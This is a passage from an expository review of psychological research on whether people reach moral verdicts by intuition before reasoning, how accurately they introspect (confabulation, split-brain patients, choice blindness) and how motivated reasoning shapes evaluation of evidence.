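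The researchers then interviewed 28 other students with a version of the original procedure. Twenty-one condemned the pair, and none of those who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. But the average student picked two reasons from a list of five before the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, and only 0.3 afterwards. Fifteen students agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe it would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had assumed they must answer as if no harm were possible.

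Some of those reasons still held despite the interviewer's challenge. Someone who condemns drunk driving because it is dangerous can still condemn it after learning that one driver got home safely. Similarly, 12 of the 21 students had objected that Julie and Mark *could have* suffered emotional harm, and the interviewer's assurance that they didn't doesn't answer that objection.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. Only 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of these 14 had condemned Julie and Mark. When the researchers interviewed them, one changed her verdict, one changed her view about norms, and one explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks. That left one student in 53 who was truly dumbfounded. Students who felt more disgust were more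 likely to condemn the pair, but disgust made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for whether students believed that the relationship would be unharmed.

These results show that the original interview was a poor way to find out whether people have reasons, but they don't show that the reasons caused the verdicts. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people may first sense that something is wrong and then infer that it is harmful. They reply that such a belief is still sincere and still gives the person a reason. This answers the charge that people are dumbfounded, but not the claim that they judge first and reason afterwards.

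McHugh, McGann and colleagues illustrate this point in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. Pat turns down a swim because changing and drying off is too much effort. John adds that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but it played no part in his decision. Similarly, students who agree that incest might do harm may not have condemned Julie and Mark for that reason.

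The same group had already repeated the original study. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) interviewed people about four scenarios. In 17% of cases people admitted they had no reason for their judgment, and in another 9% they only declared something like "it's just wrong". When people answered on a computer, 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample admitted to having no reason.

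In their reply to Royzman and colleagues, McHugh and colleagues ran three computer studies of the Julie and Mark story. In the largest, 88 of 502 people (17.5%) chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." The researchers first excluded everyone who endorsed a principle that could justify condemning the pair, as Royzman and colleagues had done. Nine of the remaining 84 people had chosen that answer. When the researchers instead excluded only people who endorsed a principle and had also mentioned it in their own words beforehand, 52 of the remaining 294 had chosen it.

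The researchers had a good argument for the change. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, 66 had endorsed one of the principles that supposedly explained why others condemned it. Agreeing with a principle therefore seems to be weak evidence that someone is using it. A further test is less convincing. The researchers asked people whether boxing and contact sports are wrong, and treated those who said no as inconsistent about harm. But a person can reasonably accept the risks of rugby and still object to risking a family relationship for fun.

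Among the 377 people in that study who still thought something was wrong, 23% admitted they had no reason and the rest said they had one. Neither figure shows how many judgments rest on reasons, because some people may have clicked that they had no reason to avoid typing one, and others may have typed a reason that had nothing to do with their verdict.

In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues looked for dumbfounding outside the West. They used two stories about taboos and two dilemmas that researchers usually expect to prompt reasoning. The table gives the share of people who called the act wrong but said they couldn't think of a reason.

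| What the person in the story does | Chinese students (42) | Indian participants (181) |
|---|---|---|
| Steals a drug to save his wife | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Pushes one person off a bridge to save five | 21.4% | 26.0% |
| Has sex with a sibling | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Eats flesh from a discarded cadaver | 31.0% | 24.3% |

Dumbfounding rates for the two taboo stories together did not differ reliably from those for the two dilemmas in either sample. A third sample, of 253 people mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, read two milder stories in place of the ones about incest and cannibalism. In this sample, 9% were dumbfounded about a broken promise to a dying mother, 16% about a family eating its dead dog, and 19% about the trolley dilemma.

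This is a problem for anyone who treats dumbfounding as the mark of an intuitive judgment. Either people also judge the Heinz and trolley dilemmas by intuition, or people often can't give a reason on demand, and that reveals little about how they reached a verdict. McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong, often without discussing why. Someone who learned a classification this way will struggle to defend it, whether or not it involves disgust.

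Researchers can also separate verdicts from reasons by burdening working memory. If finding reasons takes more mental effort than reaching a verdict, distracted people should still reach verdicts but struggle to give reasons. McHugh tested this explanation and one other in seven studies and found only weak evidence for either. A later preregistered experiment, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), provides some support for it.

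### Does disgust come first?

If intuitions cause moral judgments, researchers should be able to change a judgment by creating a feeling. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this with people who were easy to hypnotize. Under hypnosis, they told some people that they would feel a pang of disgust when they read the word "take," and told others the same about "often." Everyone then read six mildly or moderately disgusting stories, each containing one of the two words. People condemned the behavior more severely when the story contained the word they had been told would disgust them.

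Wheatley and Haidt's 2005 paper included a story about Dan, a student council representative who tries to choose discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. Dan does nothing wrong, but some people condemned him when the story contained the word that triggered their disgust. One explained that he seemed to be "up to something." This is as close as the disgust experiments come to showing rationalization directly, because the researchers knew where the feeling came from and the participants didn't. But most people didn't think Dan had done much wrong.

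Researchers then tried less exotic methods. In studies that Haidt described in 2010 as the clearest evidence so far, people judged more severely after sitting at a dirty desk, watching a disgusting video or smelling a foul spray. But the effect was very small when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, and the estimate fell to −0.01 when they corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

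This removes one of the more striking arguments for the model but doesn't refute it. A bad smell has nothing to do with the act being judged, and people may be good at keeping such unrelated feelings out of their verdicts. Their immediate reaction to incest itself could still come first and determine their verdict. The meta-analysis counts more heavily against the idea that people base moral verdicts on their general bodily state.

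Daniel Batson and colleagues manipulated what people believed about their feelings instead. They played participants stories about threats to someone's freedom or equality and gave them false readings of their bodily reactions. When participants later chose a theme for a week of university events, they tended to pick the value they thought had moved them more. Haidt counts this as evidence for intuition. But someone who believes she cares more about freedom has a reason to choose it, so participants may have been reasoning from false information about themselves.

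### Can reasoning step in before the verdict?

Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that deliberate thought can break the link between intuition and judgment. In one experiment she describes, people listened to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself, and had to switch off a light whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize described her afterwards in less stereotyped terms. They were also slower to switch off the light, which suggests that they were concentrating more on her. In another experiment, people avoided a biased first impression only if they wanted to be accurate and didn't have to rehearse a string of digits at the same time.

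These experiments suggest that effortful thinking can affect a judgment before a person settles on it. But they concern impressions of someone's character, and most of them don't test judgments about whether an act is right or wrong. Haidt could also classify them under his reasoned judgment link, in which case the disagreement is about how often that link operates. Fine cites a survey in which over 90% of people reported that their reactions to stereotyped groups differed from how they thought they should react. This shows that people notice and disapprove of some of their intuitions, but not how often they overcome them.

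She also discusses a brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. In one of its hard dilemmas, a parent can smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding and killing a whole group. A brain region associated with abstract reasoning was more active in hard dilemmas than in easy ones, especially when people approved of the act that saved more lives. On Greene's dual-process account, people who approved were using reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

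Fine considers whether participants were justifying a verdict they had already reached. She thinks this less likely, because nobody had asked them for a justification and because justification wouldn't explain the extra brain activity when they approved. The second argument is doubtful, because someone who has just approved of smothering a baby probably has more to justify, even privately, than someone who has refused. Brain imaging of this kind is also too slow to show whether the verdict or the reasoning came first, and the two-response studies found that many people give the life-saving answer immediately.

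David Pizarro and Paul Bloom raised a different objection in 2003, that a person's immediate verdict may depend on reasoning they did years ago. A rule that someone applies deliberately often enough can become automatic. If Pizarro and Bloom are right, the claim that judgment comes before reasoning can be true of a single episode and still mislead about the person's moral life as a whole. Haidt replied in *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*.

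### How often do arguments change a verdict?

People in the dumbfounding experiments rarely changed their minds. In the three computer studies by McHugh and colleagues, 65 of 723 people (9%) moved between "wrong," "neutral" and "right" after reading the counterarguments, and most of them moved only to or from "neutral." The counterarguments relied on the premise that nobody was harmed, which many participants didn't believe. A rational person who rejects that premise has no cause to accept the conclusion, so the results don't show that the other 91% are immune to reasons.

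Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other one, or for both. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their choice more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most people in every group kept their original choice. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side more favorably. That fits Haidt's picture of a lawyer building a case, although people who had chosen carefully would also tend to think the better reasons were on their side.

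Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene found that arguments can influence moral judgments in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). They gave people a story about consensual incest with either a strong or a weak argument defending it. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it leads to birth defects, so the feeling is no guide when a couple uses contraception. The weak argument was that incest increases the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among the participants who had to wait two minutes before answering.

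The better argument needed time to take effect, which is hard to explain if arguments work only by provoking feelings, particularly since it was an argument for distrusting a feeling. But the experiment doesn't show that people reason like this unprompted, because the researchers supplied the argument. In Haidt's terms, this is reasoned persuasion, though the reasoning seems to matter more than he expected. The result also depends on an interaction between two factors, and results of that type are often hard to repeat.

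Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether arguments affect what people do outside the laboratory. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, they assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, discussed the topic in class and had the option of watching a video about it. Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

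Students' lunch purchases are less likely than interview answers to reflect a wish to please the interviewer, so this is good evidence that teaching can change moral behavior, but weaker evidence about how. The students may have followed the philosophical argument, reacted to the video or picked up their classmates' disapproval, and the researchers say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference. Haidt's model allows for all of these, since each involves influence from other people.

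The human evidence therefore better supports the claim that people lean towards a verdict before they reason than the claim that they have already settled on one. People asked about a moral case usually have an answer before they have argued for it, and most keep it when challenged. But researchers have seldom established that reasoning could no longer change the answer at that point, and a minority of people do change their minds when they get a good argument and time to think about it. The evidence is weakest for solitary deliberation, where Haidt makes his boldest claim. Nearly all these experiments gave people someone else's arguments, so they reveal little about how often people change their minds by thinking a question through alone.

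## Do people know why they chose what they chose?

In the dumbfounding experiments, some people admitted that they had no reason for their verdict. Usually, though, people can readily explain their choices. To check whether an explanation is correct, a researcher needs to know independently what influenced the choice. One way is to plant an influence, let people choose, and then ask them why.

### Stockings, detergents and an unfriendly teacher

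In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described several small studies of this kind. In the best known, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

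In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon," and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Memorizing a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

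In a third study, students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who had a foreign accent and behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, while most who saw the warm version found them attractive. The students who had seen the cold version denied that disliking the teacher had affected these ratings, and wrongly believed the reverse, that these traits had made them dislike him.

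Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by looking back at what happened in their minds. To answer, they use theories that they mostly share with everyone around them. For example, most people believe that a good weave sells stockings and that their position on the table doesn't. Their explanations are therefore right only when the real cause is one they would expect. Nisbett and Wilson think that even the correct explanations come from these shared theories and not from introspection.

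Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. Participants' accounts of what had affected their ratings of her intelligence closely matched the real effects (a correlation of 0.94), but so did the guesses (0.98). Participants were very inaccurate about what had affected how much they liked her (−0.31), and so were the guessers. The two groups gave very similar answers throughout.

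### What the critics said

Nisbett and Wilson conceded several problems. People may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. A planted influence may also have been only one cause among several, and not the most important. In the detergent study, for example, if 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, then about half of those who said it after memorizing the word pairs would have done so without them, and "my mother uses it" may have been a good explanation. Nisbett and Wilson had also deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their studies therefore don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

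John Adair and Barry Spinner objected in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. They also considered the comparison with outside observers confounded. A driver and a bystander will give the same explanation for why the driver stopped at a red light, but their agreement doesn't show that the driver has no memory of seeing the light. Another weakness of the job-applicant study is that each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. Other critics reanalyzed its data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

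*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that researchers have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. If a shopper inspects the stockings from left to right and the last pair really does look finest to her, "It looked finest" accurately describes how she decided, even though she doesn't know why it looked that way. This is a fair defense of the shopper, but much of the report claim still holds, because someone who relied on her explanation wouldn't know that moving the stockings would change her choice.

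*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes how research of this kind stalled. Peter White reviewed the research after ten years and concluded that the original thesis was untestable, because nobody could determine how much introspection contributed to a given explanation.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) has since provided much better evidence that people can introspect. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or movies to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size for homes or quality of plot for movies. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86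 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. Participants' reports were also more accurate than the estimates of observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison with observers as the test for genuine awareness.

Morris and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them together. Only 40% of their participants did, and the rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. People were less accurate at reporting which shortcuts they had used than at reporting the weights.

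These results are compatible with the stockings study. People seem to know fairly well which of the features they were shown they were considering, but not what else affected them. You can know that you gave a lot of weight to the size of a home without knowing why size matters to you. In the experiments on habitual goals, for example, an irrelevant reward could make a goal attractive, and a person could report the goal accurately without knowing about the reward's effect.

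### Split-brain patients and the interpreter

Some of the most striking false explanations come from split-brain patients. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. A picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, while speech usually depends on the left. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes the typical result, in which the patient says he saw nothing but his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, points to a related picture.

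In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a snowy scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He didn't mention the snow, which his left hemisphere hadn't seen. Gazzaniga came to believe that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter," which makes sense of a person's behavior using whatever information it has.

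This is a very clear example of the report claim, because the researchers knew why the patient's hand had chosen the shovel and had reason to think his speaking hemisphere didn't. But decades of split-brain research are based on a small group of patients. According to the review *Split-Brain*, some of them had only the corpus callosum cut, while others also lost other connections between the hemispheres.

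Researchers also disagree about how divided these patients are. *Hemispheric disparity theory* says that Roger Sperry, who led the early research, tried to show that they have two separate conscious experiences. Yet *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that the patients don't report a second personality. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients could say whether and where something had appeared on either side, but couldn't compare what was on the left with what was on the right. If that is typical, the speaking hemisphere is less isolated than the textbook account suggests, although it may still not know that the other hemisphere saw snow.

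The larger difficulty is generalizing from these patients to everyone else. In an intact brain, information about the snow would cross to the left hemisphere, and the person would presumably mention it. The experiments show that people can explain their actions fluently without the relevant information, and without noticing that it is missing. We need other evidence to tell whether healthy people often lack such information.

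### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to study false explanations in healthy people one choice at a time. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter held up two cards, and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

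For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, showing the other face. He used sleight of hand to pass the participant the hidden card, which showed the face they had turned down. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). The total rose to at most 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. People did no better when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

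Most participants then explained why they had chosen the face in their hand. A few of these explanations must have been false. For instance, one person said he had picked a woman for her dark hair when he had picked a blonde. Others must have been based on the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Many explanations, such as "nice eyes," could have applied to either face.

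The researchers compared these explanations with ones people gave for choices they had actually made. Raters who didn't know which were which scored both kinds for emotion, detail and certainty, and the researchers found no differences between the two sets of scores. In their 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues analyzed 391 further explanations by counting words and using a statistical method that compares meanings, and found very few differences.

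The comparison shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is true. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that people normally make up their reasons and that truthful explanations are the exception. The comparison doesn't establish this, because made-up explanations can resemble truthful ones without being more common. The finding also matters for language models, on which researchers have since tried the same kind of swap.

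The same group found similar results when people tasted jam. Shoppers chose between two flavors, and the researchers then gave them the rejected one to taste again as if it were their choice. Even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, people noticed no more than half the swaps.

### Moral and political opinions

A preference between two strangers' faces is trivial, and people may have no settled view to defend, so Hall, Johansson and colleagues tried the method on moral opinions shortly before a general election in Sweden. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements, left the ratings unchanged, and asked participants to explain some of their ratings. An experimenter read each reversed statement aloud and asked the participant to confirm that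 they agreed or disagreed with it.

People noticed about a third of the reversals at once when the statements were about general moral principles, and said later that they had noticed another 8%. They noticed nearly half at once when the statements were about current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals.

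Participants may have accepted some of these reversals because they held no strong view. Many people could sincerely argue either side of one of the statements, that a society should care more about its citizens' welfare than about their personal integrity. But participants also missed 31% of the reversals of statements they had given the most extreme rating possible, which is harder to explain by a lack of conviction.

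### When people notice

One explanation is that people accept a false choice when they have little internal evidence about the real one. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tested this with 30 people while recording electrical activity from their scalps. Each person looked at a superimposed face and spiral and chose which to attend to. A computer used the recording to infer their choice and displayed its answer, but on a quarter of trials it displayed the opposite answer. People then said which image they had attended to and how sure they were.

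Participants' reports matched the computer's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. After false feedback, 46% of the reports people were confident about were correct, compared with 66% of those they were unsure about. Confident errors were most common when the brain signal favoring one image was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with external cues, and rely on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

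This is plausible, but the computer's mistakes seriously complicate it. In training, it identified the right image only about 78% of the time. When it was wrong, the "false" feedback was true, and someone who confidently agreed with it would still be counted as confabulating. If the computer did equally well in the main experiment, and people always accepted feedback that was in fact true, such cases would make up about half of the apparent confabulations. The researchers checked whether their measure of internal evidence merely reflected the computer's accuracy and found that it didn't. This supports the pattern they reported, but the overall rate of confabulation could still be inflated. They also asked people only what they had chosen, not why.

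In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) studied one of the cues people use. Eighty people chose between faces by moving a mouse cursor to where their preferred face had been before a card covered it. On some trials the computer swapped the faces, on some it forced the cursor toward the wrong face, and on some it did both, so people still got the face they wanted. They could press a button to say they preferred the other face.

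| What the computer did | Face that appeared | Share of trials in which people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one they had chosen | 1.6% |
| Swapped the faces | The other one | 23% |
| Diverted the cursor | The other one | 73% |
| Both | The one they had chosen | 59% |

People saw the face they wanted in both the first and last rows, but in the last row most of them confidently turned it down. They seem to have inferred what they wanted partly from where they had tried to move the cursor. That inference is usually sensible, and they had no reason to suspect two errors that canceled out. Still, their mistake suggests that people don't simply compare the result with a clear memory of their choice.

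People also notice more swaps when they know or care about the options. In research that Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) review in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps, and people answering questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, detected almost all of them. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no effect of self-relevance, and the offer of a prize made no reliable difference in Grassi and colleagues' own experiment.

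That experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether people who say nothing have really failed to notice. Forty-one people chose between color photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong photograph eight times. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they picked out more than four-fifths of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, with few false alarms. Of the ten people who had never said anything, nine explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it.

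Grassi and colleagues suspect that people in earlier studies also noticed swaps without mentioning them. The evidence for the original card trick is mixed. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their experiment with black-and-white faces, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils still widened, but their brains could have registered a mismatch without their being aware of it. In the photograph experiment, 30 of the 41 people brought up the swaps when the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special. When asked a similar open question after the card trick, people brought up only one swap they hadn't already mentioned. According to The Psychologist, Johansson also said that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said that they would have noticed if someone had swapped the faces, and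 many were astonished to learn the truth. These reactions are hard to explain if people had silently noticed. Silent noticing probably accounts for much of the effect in the computer versions and less of it in the original experiment.

### A mistake about the choice, or a new preference?

Suppose someone chooses grapefruit jam, receives cinnamon-apple, and praises its sweetness. Philosophers have proposed two explanations. One is that she still prefers grapefruit and is wrong about her own choice. The other is that believing she chose cinnamon-apple has led her to prefer it, so she is right about what she likes now and wrong only in thinking she liked it all along. Dominic Lopes defends the second explanation even for the experiment with faces.

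The best evidence for a change of preference comes from what people do later. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people who accepted a political opinion that the researchers had reversed still leaned toward it a week later. The shift was larger among people who had explained the opinion than among those who had only acknowledged it. Opinions that the researchers hadn't reversed stayed the same, so random changes of mind don't explain the shift.

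The evidence for faces is less consistent. In the cursor experiment, people who had rejected the face they wanted were less likely to choose it again, but simply swapping the faces had no reliable effect on later choices. Even where later choices shift, people may be trying to stay consistent with what they think they chose before, without liking it any better. Both accounts could also be right, for different people or different kinds of choice.

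Which account is correct matters less for the report claim. Someone who says "I chose her because she had dark hair" is making a claim about the past, and a preference that formed afterwards can't make it true. On the second account, though, reasons that played no part in the first choice may affect the next one, so a person who starts by rationalizing an opinion may end up holding it partly for those reasons.

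Neither account implies that the person is lying. *Stranger than Fiction* quotes a definition on which people confabulate when they don't know the answer to a question but, instead of admitting this, give one with no intention to deceive. A liar says something she believes to be false and wants her listener to believe it. Someone with a new preference may describe it sincerely. The people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment who noticed the wrong photograph and invented reasons for it don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. They knew they hadn't chosen it, but many assumed that the experimenter knew this too and wanted them to play along.

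## How does wanting a conclusion bend human reasoning?

People who defend a face they never chose believe they have already made their choice. Motivated reasoning can start earlier, before a person has reached any verdict. Someone who hopes for a particular conclusion may search for evidence selectively or weigh it unfairly, and may then report the resulting reasons quite accurately. Motivated reasoning therefore bears directly on the steering claim.

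Psychologists used to disagree about whether wishes affect reasoning at all. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) describes the main criticism from the 1970s, that every supposed example had another explanation. A student who fails an exam and calls it unfair may be protecting her pride, but she may also have good reason to think she knows the subject. Kunda responded by spelling out how a wish could influence reasoning, then looking for evidence of each step.

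### Kunda's account

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Someone can have both at once, as when a patient wants to know what is wrong with him and also hopes it's nothing.

Suppose a student wants to believe that she will do well at university. On Kunda's account, she searches her memory for support, and past successes come to mind more readily than failures. She may also construct new beliefs, such as a theory that stubborn people make good students. She accepts the conclusion if she thinks her case would persuade a dispassionate observer, and has to give it up if she can't build such a case. She doesn't realize that she would have recalled different memories if she had wanted a different conclusion.

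The student's wish steers her reasoning without deciding her conclusion in advance, as caution does in the example of the loan to a cousin.

Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong found evidence that people search their memories for support for the conclusions they want, and that there are limits to what this lets them believe. They led some people to believe that extraversion helps students succeed, and others that introversion does. Extraverts and introverts alike described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was useful. But whichever trait they thought was useful, the extraverts rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did, so people didn't simply adopt whatever self-image they wanted. When asked for memories, people who had learned to value introversion recalled more examples of their own introverted behavior, and did so faster.

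Later research offers only modest support for biased memory in general. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, cite a meta-analysis in which people remembered welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect was small and varied widely between studies. One reason may be that people sometimes need to remember unwelcome facts to argue against them. Hutmacher and colleagues think the clearest evidence for motivated reasoning comes from how people evaluate information once they have it.

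Kunda suggests that wishes also affect which rules of inference people use. In one problem, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was a green cab. If only 15% of the city's cabs are green and the witness is right 80% of the time, the chance that the cab was green is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41%. Most people ignore how rare green cabs are and give a much higher figure. But people did take that rarity into account when researchers asked them to answer as the green cab company's lawyer would. Kunda notes that the "lawyers" may just have thought harder, without looking specifically for a rule that would help their client.

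Accuracy goals usually reduce bias. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. This suggests that they took in the evidence more carefully, rather than just presenting their conclusions more cautiously. But in another experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal might even strengthen a directional one, because someone who works harder can build a better case for what she already wants to believe.

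### Stopping when the answer is welcome

A person can also bias a conclusion by deciding when to stop looking for evidence. In one experiment in Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), people turned over cards with information about a student's abilities. According to Decision Science News, they kept looking for something good to say about a student they liked, but stopped after a few cards if they disliked him.

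In another experiment, people dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to test for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly led to disease later in life. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. The researchers told some people that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

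This strategy can distort a conclusion even if the person reads every test correctly. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, and a man accepts a healthy result but repeats the test after an unhealthy one and believes the second result. If he is ill, a single test would wrongly come back healthy 10% of the time, but his strategy would lead him to the wrong conclusion 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time.

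People treat arguments in a similar way. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that when an argument conflicts with people's beliefs, they spend longer on it and raise more objections to it. In Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), people reading about gun control and affirmative action argued against the points they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically. When they could choose which side's arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's.

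Psychologists disagree about whether wanting a conclusion mainly changes how much people think or how they think. On the first view, people scrutinize unwelcome information more, but in the usual way. On the second, which is closer to Kunda's, they use different rules and comparisons to judge it. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that both could be true. The difference matters for detecting the bias, because a person's writing may show that they applied a rule inconsistently but won't show that they never looked for an objection.

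### Judging a study by its result

In the classic experiment on evaluating evidence, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and selected 48, half strongly in favor and half strongly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side's study had the better method overall.

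Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. In both experiments, participants used a scale from −8 to 8 to rate how well each study had been done.

| Who rated the studies | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 1979, opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Replication, supporters | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Replication, opponents | −0.6 | 2.3 |

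The bias in the ratings replicated well. The students gave respectable reasons for their ratings, such as a small sample or a missing control variable, but used them more readily against the study they disliked. The materials included criticisms of each study, so the students didn't have to come up with these objections alone.

Lord and colleagues also reported that mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart. When asked how their views had changed, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor, and opponents 1.7 points further against. This result is the more famous of the two, but the evidence for it is much weaker. After reading only a brief summary of each study's findings, both groups said they had moved in the direction of the evidence. They diverged after reading the details and criticisms. Guess and Coppock add that no replication found polarization when researchers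 measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed.

The original experiment also lacked a control group, since everyone read both studies. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, and found that supporters and opponents both shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent. People seem to rate an unwelcome study lower without ignoring it, which fits Kunda's view that wanting a conclusion has limited influence on reasoning.

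### Do better reasoners use their skill selectively?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, predicted that people who are better at reasoning would be more biased on political questions. A voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but he can lose friends if his opinion differs from theirs. He therefore has a reason to reach the conclusion his group favors, and a skilled reasoner is better able to do so.

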